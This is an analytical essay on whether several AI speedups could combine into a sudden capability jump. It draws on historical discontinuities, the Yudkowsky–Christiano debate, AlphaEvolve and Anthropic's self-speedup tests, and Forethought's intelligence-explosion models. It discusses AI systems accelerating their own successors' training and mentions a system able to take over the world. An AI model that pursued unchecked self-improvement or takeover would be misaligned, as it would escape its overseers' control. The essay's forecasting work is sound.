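Different kinds of speedup take different amounts of time to reach users. New code can go into service within days, while a new chip usually takes two to three years. A new training method needs testing at several scales, because a gain on a small model may disappear on a large one.

Suppose researchers discover three speedups on the same day, and each one reaches users at a random time in the following two years. The chance that all three arrive within three months of one another is 4 percent, and the chance that they arrive within a year of one another is 50 percent. Delays like these break up clusters that have a common cause. They don't change how often independent speedups cluster, because random delays push some of these apart and bring others together.

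Adoption adds another delay. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) gives the example of a new audio player, which people could copy to every computer in the world at once but which spreads gradually because everyone already has a player that is only slightly worse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A thousandfold speedup would give users a much stronger reason to switch.

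Some delays make speedups arrive together. A company that knows when its new chip will be ready can prepare the code and the model in advance and launch all three on the same day. A sudden jump is therefore more plausible when one company controls the speedups than when they are spread across many companies.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

We can check these calculations against the historical record. The research group AI Impacts looked for technologies that had improved suddenly. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. It studied the cases for which it could find data, a total of 38 trends in 21 areas.

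For each new record, they calculated

size of jump in years = progress since the last record / previous yearly rate − years since the last record.

If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, the new record brought 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. This method doesn't count catching up, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in one day scores zero. The study can therefore miss sudden gains that come from slack.

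Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. But many of those trends were too noisy or too short for the jump to be surprising. Ten events brought more than a hundred years of progress at once and also broke clearly with the earlier trend. The sizes in the table come from AI Impacts. Most of the explanations come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), and Grace is often unsure of them.

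| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 | Egypt's first colossal stone building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 | one engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 | a cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 | the first cable had failed within weeks |
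| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude | 227 | Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed across the Atlantic | 351 | aeroplanes gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge spans | over 100 | a new theory of design and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | new physics and enormous spending |
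| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 | rockets gained enough range |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide, 1987 | superconducting temperature | 140 | a new family of materials |

In Grace's account, none of the ten jumps came from several large advances arriving together. The transatlantic flight comes closest to being a combination of small advances. Aeroplanes had become steadily faster since 1903, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When one did in 1919, sixteen years of improvement affected the record all at once, and the crossing was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship's.

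The intercontinental missile followed the same pattern, with a stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it has to start at about 7,000 knots or more. Any missile that could make the crossing was therefore much faster than the aeroplanes of the day. Grace points out that anyone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this jump. A threshold can thus turn gradual progress into a sudden result, which people can anticipate if they measure the right components.

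The size of a jump depends on the measure and on the expected trend. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner. British warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, rather than 400, when compared with a curve that continues that acceleration. Nuclear weapons multiplied the energy per weight of explosive by more than two thousand, but they may not have made explosive power any cheaper.

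There is some historical evidence that speedups cluster. Grace found that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of these, a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden speedup is a reason to expect more fast progress.

However, the largest clear jumps were not concentrated in a few trends. There were 14, counting an event once for each trend it affected. If 14 jumps fell at random on 38 trends, the Poisson formula predicts that about 26 trends would have none, 10 would have one, and 2 would have more than one, which is what the study found. The close match is partly luck, since the trends cover periods of very different lengths and some of them overlap. With smaller and less clear jumps included, the total is 88, and the formula predicts about 4 trends without any. The study found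 18, so these jumps were concentrated in certain trends, perhaps the ones with the noisiest data.

Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years. The best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, which combined a known algorithm, fast code and a suitable chip, was only a few years ahead of trend in the ImageNet contest. But that comparison relies on just two years of earlier results, too few to establish a trend.

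### Correcting for the choice of cases

On average, a trend in the AI Impacts study had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1 percent per decade. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The study measured final performance, so it would have recorded a jump whether one advance or several caused it. Its low rate is therefore evidence against the whole argument for a sudden jump, not only against the idea that speedups arrive together.

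The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one, and 18 probably did not. He judged that 12 of the 50 technologies (24 percent) had big discontinuities, including printing, aviation, radar and the transistor.

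Sempere then assumed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent. For technologies that have a big discontinuity, he estimated the chance of one at roughly 1 percent a year. Together, these figures give about 0.1 percent a year for a technology in general, the same as AI Impacts' average. For AI, he raised the chance of a large, clear discontinuity to 30 percent, but admitted he had no systematic method for this adjustment.

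Sempere's sample is less selective, but his measurements are much looser. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) marks aviation as a big discontinuity on the grounds that the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". That is a judgement about people, and another reader might have marked aviation differently. Aviation is also a broad category that includes speed, range, altitude, cost and many other measures, so it is more likely to contain a jump somewhere than any single measure is. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker support than it seems.

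### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's 2018 case for gradual progress is that people can build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI system first, because it is easier, and that this version would have nearly as large an effect on the world. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

The mechanism is that investors can fund a less powerful system earlier and profit from it in the meantime. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much for a system that could only transform it. By the same argument, somebody would already be selling a system with one or two of the speedups before anyone combined all three.

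Yudkowsky accepts that inventions nearly always have earlier versions but denies that these must have nearly as large an effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas does not have to work 95 percent as well as one with all 20. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He knows of no cryptocurrency that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

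His clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the reaction grows only if each generation of neutrons is larger than the last. If every generation is 0.999 times the size of the one before, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations. At 1.001 times, it grows by about the same factor. The two almost identical reactors might differ by only an hour of construction. A speedup could have a similarly large effect if it carried an AI system across such a threshold.

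The worse version may also go unnoticed. Yudkowsky argues that it might not produce a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend 100 million dollars on a larger version. It might also have little effect outside the laboratory. An AI system that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years.

AI Impacts explains why investment might smooth out even a sharp threshold. Suppose a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the faster gun would also cost far more. This only works if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance, and Yudkowsky doubts that they usually do.

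Christiano objected that Yudkowsky's view made few predictions that anyone could check before the end. He argued that if an AI system could go from useless to world-changing without useful intermediate versions, some ordinary products should also jump from no value to enormous value. Yudkowsky replied that regulation and slow adoption would hide many such jumps. This makes his position hard to test with sales figures, but the jumps should still appear in measurements of AI systems' speed and cost.

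### Crowded and neglected fields

Yudkowsky and Christiano both used the Go program AlphaGo as evidence. Yudkowsky noted that it contained little new technology but still broke the trend in Go. Christiano answered that such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field where a single programmer had written the leading program, and that this one equaled only a few years of progress. He expects large gains to be rare in the leading AI systems because many well-funded teams have already found the easy ones. An individual project can still improve suddenly when its developers learn about a known technique.

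The historical study fits this view. AI Impacts separated features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures close to the product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Trends in features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.3 for trends in the main-purpose measures. People presumably work hardest on what they mainly want, which would leave fewer large gains to find. But the main-purpose group contains only six trends, and Grace lists the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

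Yudkowsky replies that a field can attract heavy investment while particular approaches within it are neglected. When AlphaGo was developed, many companies were investing billions in better software, but no other medium-sized team with a large company's chips was building a similar system. Governments had also spent heavily on weapons before anyone built an atomic bomb. He thinks somebody could similarly spend a billion dollars on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, even while the whole industry was spending trillions.

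They also disagreed about chips. Yudkowsky suggested that Google's TPUs were a significant jump over GPUs, and that a similar chip for some key application could cause a jump while everything else progressed smoothly. Christiano thought TPUs were about as good as GPUs, or slightly worse, and that GPUs were expensive mainly because Nvidia could charge ten times what they cost to make. He expected competition to erode that markup. If the markup was that large, a price war could cut the cost of computing severalfold without any technical advance, and could do so in less time than it takes to design a new chip.

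The efficiency argument applies best to training Transformers on GPUs and TPUs, where thousands of engineers work and most of the gains they find are small. Until recently, few people worked on chips with a built-in model. A small team at Taalas built one that was far faster for a single user than the best hardware on sale, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that large gains can remain in a well-funded field. But the first chip ran only a small, old model, as Christiano would have predicted, and AMD agreed to buy the company less than six months after it announced the chip.

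## AI systems that find speedups

Whether several large speedups arrive together depends mostly on how often large speedups occur. AI systems might make them more frequent, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once to search for speedups in chips, algorithms and code. Each speedup they find can also make the next search faster, since the systems run on the same kind of chips and code that they improve.

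Both effects have limits. Copies of an AI system that work on the same program will often find the same improvement, so a thousand copies find less than a thousand times as much as one. A speedup reduces the compute needed for the next search only if it applies to something the search uses. For example, a faster way to simulate proteins doesn't reduce the compute needed to run a language model.

### Propose, run, measure, keep

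Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of this kind. An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, some instructions and an evaluator, which is a second program that checks whether an answer is correct and scores it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle that follows. In each round, AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, and a language model writes changes to them. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs the new versions, the evaluator ranks them, and only the best correct ones go into the database for later rounds.

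AlphaEvolve also keeps programs that differ in length or complexity, or lets several separate populations develop side by side, because keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the database with near-copies of one program. It uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for better suggestions. Many processors can generate candidates in parallel (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

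The method needs a quick and reliable score. Running and timing a kernel, a short program that performs one heavy calculation on a chip, takes only a moment. Scoring a new model architecture would take longer, because the evaluator would have to train several models.

Google reported several gains from using AlphaEvolve in its own systems. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also sped up one version of FlashAttention by up to 32.5 percent and made a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model, 23 percent faster. The faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time. By Amdahl's law, eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini, so this is a case of an AI system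 speeding up the training of its successors. But it would take about 230 gains of 1 percent to make training ten times as fast.

The saving in engineers' time was larger. Google DeepMind says tuning a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. Its update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system found better rules for managing a cache in two days, where an earlier effort by people had taken months. If gains were spread out over time because engineers needed so long to find them, they can now arrive much closer together.

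The update also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and that Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry, sped up training and inference about fourfold for models that predict the forces between atoms. These gains are far larger than the 1 percent for Gemini, probably because fewer people had tuned the programs beforehand. All of these figures come from Google, which chose the cases.

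AlphaEvolve's gains were mostly small, even on famous mathematical problems. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

### Results that outsiders can check

Other developers have since built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source example that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems. That makes it less likely that one company could use such a system to get far ahead of the others.

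The best independent evidence from 2026 comes from the NanoGPT speedrun contest. By April, METR had counted four recent records that contestants credited to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The contest's rules guard against lucky runs, so the gains are real, and they came after people had spent nearly two years fixing the easy inefficiencies. But four records are a small share of the total, and the average record is a small gain.

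METR (2026) has also proposed comparing agents with people on cost, by estimating how much each would improve the program with a given budget. Agents may do better with small budgets, but if their progress levels off sooner, people become better value above a certain budget, which METR calls the expenditure horizon. METR estimates very roughly that each further 1 percent of speed in the NanoGPT contest now costs $2,500 in human labour. The comparison covers only agents working alone. The Decoder considers this perhaps its biggest limitation, since researchers normally use AI as a tool.

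Automated search should find most of its easy gains in programs that people have neglected because the savings would not cover the cost of human labour. The leading laboratories' main training code is not among them. For a company that spends $100 million on a training run, a 1 percent saving is worth $1 million, so it would pay people to find that saving even if the work cost a hundred times what it does in the contest. For a program that costs $50,000 a year to run, the same saving is worth $500, which is too little to justify paying a person but enough to justify using agents that can do the work for a few dollars.

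### Fifty-two times on one training program

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger speedup. Each time the company releases a model, it asks that model to make code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

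A factor of 52 is almost three fourfold gains in a row. Anthropic warns that the factor depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, and cautions against reading it as a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all did the same task, and the result rose 17-fold in eleven months.

A laboratory's main training code has much less room for speedups. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that already runs at 50 percent of the chip's limit, so tuning can at most double its speed. An agent that speeds up neglected code 52-fold might therefore speed up well-tuned code by only a few percent, which is roughly what Google found with Gemini.

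But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used just 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and 90 percent on experiments. Researchers often write code for an experiment quickly and use it only a few times, so it may be less efficient than the code for final runs. If agents doubled the speed of all experiments and left the final runs unchanged, the same research would need 45 percent less computing, a speedup of 1.8. Anthropic's test is probably a better guide to savings on experiments than to savings on training its next model.

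### Returns above and below one

A speedup of 1.8 is modest, but faster experiments may lead to further speedups. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the non-profit institute Forethought, considers what would happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed.

In a simple model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), progress slows down, because the number of researchers only doubles each time. The doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the total never exceeds 8 months, however many doublings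 follow.

The returns parameter *r* summarizes this race between harder problems and more researchers. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. One more doubling of software therefore requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

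The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, as in Forethought's examples. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, five doublings equal two and a half years of software progress, and twenty equal ten years, which is enough for a discontinuity.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
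|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 31 months | 87,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 10 months | 91 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |

A few years' progress could therefore happen within a year even if *r* is somewhat below 1. A jump of ten years depends almost entirely on whether *r* reaches 1. Forethought stresses that none of this requires a single large step, because many ordinary improvements would produce the jump by arriving faster and faster. This route to sudden progress therefore does not need the first premise of the efficiency argument.

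*r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limit. Training a new model also takes about three months at present, which rules out a doubling every few days. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain in efficiency, they could train in a third of the time and still have a factor of 10 left for a stronger model.

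### Estimates of *r*

Estimates of *r* from past data divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need to learn, and 3.5 for SAT solvers.

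Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. It raises them by up to a factor of 2 because improvements after training multiply with better training methods. It raises them by perhaps another factor of 2 because software also gives models new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. The result is a range of 1 to 4. Forethought lowers this to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed number of chips, because the past gains came while researchers were also getting more chips. Its companion essay, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cites a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

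The adjustments matter as much as the data. The first, upward adjustment assumes that separate gains multiply, so it is too large if improvements before and after training partly fix the same weaknesses. Both of Forethought's final ranges run from well below 1 to well above it, so they don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### Software, chip design and factories

AI systems could also improve their own hardware. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ in how long an improvement takes to lead to further improvements. The figures in the table are Forethought's rough guesses and don't account for obstacles such as regulation.

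| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | research at AI companies | training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | research at chip companies and their suppliers | changing factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | building and running the factories | building new factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold |

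The slower loops are more likely to sustain themselves. According to Forethought, each doubling of total research effort on hardware has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If robots could build everything that robots and factories need, twice as many robots would build at least twice as many new ones. The loops also add to one another, and Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent for software and chip technology together and at 90 percent for all three loops.

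A jump within months would have to come from software, because chips take time to produce, however quickly an AI system improves their circuits. The chip-technology loop has already begun on a small scale. In 2025, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and Google DeepMind now describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for TPU design.

In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software quickly improves by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down, and gains from chips follow later and more slowly. At a doubling every six months, that improvement equals about five years of software progress. Achieving it in a year or two would be remarkable, but it would fall short of a ten-year discontinuity.

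### Experiments need chips

Many copies of an AI researcher can think at once, but testing their ideas uses chips that the copies also need. If progress in software has depended on running more and larger experiments every year, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. The historical record cannot rule this out, because the number of researchers and the amount of computing have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to separate their effects, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, was inconclusive.

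Forethought argues that AI systems doing research could get more out of limited computing in several ways. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. With plenty of time, these systems could also plan each experiment better, catch mistakes before starting, and stop a run as soon as its result is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools around a finished model, need little computing to test. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.

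The last answer is weaker for gains that depend on scale, which account for most of the measured progress in training. A researcher who compared only single small runs would have dismissed the Chinchilla correction. A series of small runs can show that a method improves faster with scale, but the size of the gain at full scale stays very uncertain until someone does a large run.

In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the question and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using $18,000 of computing and a total of 800 hours of work. But their method did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

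There is a further difficulty if good algorithms only pay off on large machines. Cunningham and colleagues show this with an extreme case. Let *A* be the quality of the algorithms, *T* the compute used for training and *C* the resulting capability. Forecasters usually assume that *C* = *A* × *T*, so that better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises *C* from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 doesn't increase *C* any further until the developer has more compute. Automated researchers could therefore discover excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

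Cunningham and colleagues also argue that developers expected to have much more compute each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work best at a fixed scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for such methods, but the record of the past decade doesn't show how many they would find. A 1,000-fold software gain on fixed hardware would therefore need discoveries of a kind few people have tried to make.

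### The strength of the loop in 2026

Today's AI systems do only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the systems' help must grow for the loop to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. For this to happen, the product of three quantities must exceed 1.

The first factor is the return to research, which plays the same role as Forethought's *r*. It is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency. A tenfold gain in efficiency is estimated to add about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The third is how much each extra point increases research output. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, each point has to increase research output by at least 15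 percent.

Hardly any data exist on the third quantity, so it is estimated from surveys. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

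The fourfold figure is probably too high. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and a METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. People's work is only one part of research, which also requires experiments. The calculation also combines a survey about one model with the score of another.

Other uncertainties make a self-sustaining loop more likely. Ho estimates that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and nothing else changed, the return to research is about 2.1, and a gain of 3.2 times over the 16 points would be enough to sustain the loop. The employees' fourfold estimate would then be above the threshold, while METR's range would be below it. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over all 16 points would not show. If the first 8 points brought a gain of 1.3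 times and the last 8 brought the rest of the fourfold gain, the latest points added about 15 percent each. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, and they don't rule out that the loop will sustain itself in the near future.

Research at the leading companies is changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, although it must have started at 1 percent or less. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reviewing the code has become a bottleneck.

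Anthropic tested its models' research judgement by picking 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asking the models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than if the moments had been picked at random, because a bad choice is easier to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

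Partial automation could still produce a temporary spurt. Suppose that training involves two kinds of work that cost the same, and AI systems can improve only one of them, perhaps because its results are easier to check. By Amdahl's law, they could never quite double the overall efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts. In their model, progress would accelerate rapidly for a while, then stall until AI systems learned to improve the other kind of work too.

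In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible because a system could build its successor without help and progress could still slow down if *r* is below 1 or experiments have to wait for chips.

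## What a speedup does for capability

The argument for a sudden jump also requires that speedups increase capability, which depends on how developers and users use them.

### Three uses of a speedup

Lower latency gives the same answers sooner. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic charges users of Claude Fable 5.2 twice as much per token for output that is 2.5 times as fast. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in tests by Artificial Analysis. If the model spent all of that time writing tokens, the fast mode would cut it to 18 minutes and raise the cost to about $53, for the same score. Speed matters more when there is a deadline, because a faster model can do more reasoning in the time available.

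When inference gets cheaper, developers and users can run more of it for the same money. A model can reason for longer about each question or attempt it many times, or many copies of the model can work on different questions. The model's weights stay the same, so it has learned nothing new, but it may solve problems it used to get wrong.

Cheaper training lets a developer train a model with more compute for the same budget, which usually produces a better model. This is the only use of a speedup that changes the model's weights. The new model may succeed on its first attempt at tasks the old one failed every time.

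Taalas's HC1 chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at 17,000 tokens per second, but this speed doesn't improve the quality of each answer. Epoch AI gives the model a score of 115 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, while Claude Fable 5 scores 162.

Cheaper inference can also make training cheaper, because developers train reasoning models partly on the models' own attempts at problems. This doesn't apply to inference on a chip with fixed weights.

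### Ten times the training compute

Extra training compute brings diminishing returns. With Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 for modern Transformers, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above its floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. Each tenfold increase therefore removes about 19 percent of the remaining loss above the floor. A 44-fold increase removes 30 percent, and a 400-fold increase removes 43 percent.

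The exponent is uncertain. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the Chinchilla study, in which halving this part of the loss takes about 90 times as much compute. That implies an exponent of about 0.154, so ten times more compute would remove 30 percent of it.

Users care about correct answers, not loss. To connect the two, Fogelson and colleagues assume that an answer has *T* tokens, that the model must get every one right, and that its errors are independent. If *L* is the loss above its floor, the chance of a correct answer is

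accuracy = e^(−*L* × *T*).

With the exponent of 0.093, ten times more training compute would raise a model's accuracy from 50 to 57 percent, or from 90 to 92 percent. A tenfold saving in training is worth a lot of money, but a user might not notice an accuracy gain of that size.

### More inference for the same model

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving any question on a test. If every attempt were independent, ten attempts would solve 65 percent of the questions and 44 attempts would solve 99 percent. Real scores rise more slowly because questions differ in difficulty, and extra attempts soon go mostly to the hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues report that the share of questions solved within *k* attempts often follows

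log(share solved) = *a* × *k*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are negative. With *b* at −0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, a model that solves 10 percent of questions at the first attempt would solve 32 percent in 10 attempts, 56 percent in 100, 75 percent in 1,000 and 86 percent in 10,000.

These gains are useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A computer can easily test a program or check a formal proof, but it's impractical for a person to read a thousand legal memos to find the good one.

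The gains from longer reasoning also level off. In several board games, a program's rating stops rising once it has enough time per move. Fogelson and colleagues also cite sharply diminishing returns to inference on METR's time horizon, which measures how long people need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* gives a recent example. At its maximum setting, Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65, using almost four times as many tokens as the median model. One setting lower, it tied with its competitors at 62.

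The best estimate of how far inference can replace training comes from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve of test scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's older GPT models, and used it to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much as GPT-4o used. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

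Judging by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without longer reasoning, roughly half of this gain came from the additional training and half from the longer reasoning. If the two halves multiply to 10, each is worth a factor of about 3. But longer reasoning made the model's answers 10 to 20 times as long. By these figures, 10 to 20 times more inference had the same effect as about 3 times more pretraining, and the extra inference is needed again for every question.

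The estimate is rough because it relies on few models, leaves out other improvements made at the same time, and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially its predecessor with reasoning training. The gain also varies widely by task. Epoch AI found almost no improvement on about a tenth of the tests it examined, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. The gain was much larger in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Cheaper inference is therefore a good substitute for a better model when the model can already solve a problem some of the time and a correct answer is easy to recognize.

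### Fourteen points a year

If large speedups produced jumps in general capability, the jumps should appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many tests because, according to Epoch AI, a single test usually becomes too easy within one to three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 166. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, or about 15 points a year.

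The arrival of reasoning was the nearest thing to a jump, and its lasting effect was a faster trend. The best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released the full version of o1. By AI Impacts' formula for the size of a jump, with a previous rate of 6 points a year, this rise equals 12.7/6 − 0.5, or 1.6 years of progress. It equals 3.7 years at the rate of 3 points a year seen between March 2023 and June 2024. Both figures are well short of ten years. Since then, the largest step from one record to the next has been 3.2 points, in April 2026, which is less than three months of progress and about as large as the uncertainty in a single score.

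Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. By that estimate, a 44-fold gain in training efficiency would add 25 points, or 1.8 years of progress at the current rate of 14 points a year, and a 400-fold gain would add 39 points, or 2.8 years. Ten years of progress at the current rate would be 140 points and would take a gain of about 2 billion times. At the older rate of 6 points a year, ten years of progress would be 60 points and would take a 10,000-fold gain, so a speedup has to be larger to stand out when AI is improving faster.

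### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the same period, looks completely different. Created by the ARC Prize Foundation, it makes an AI system play unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent.

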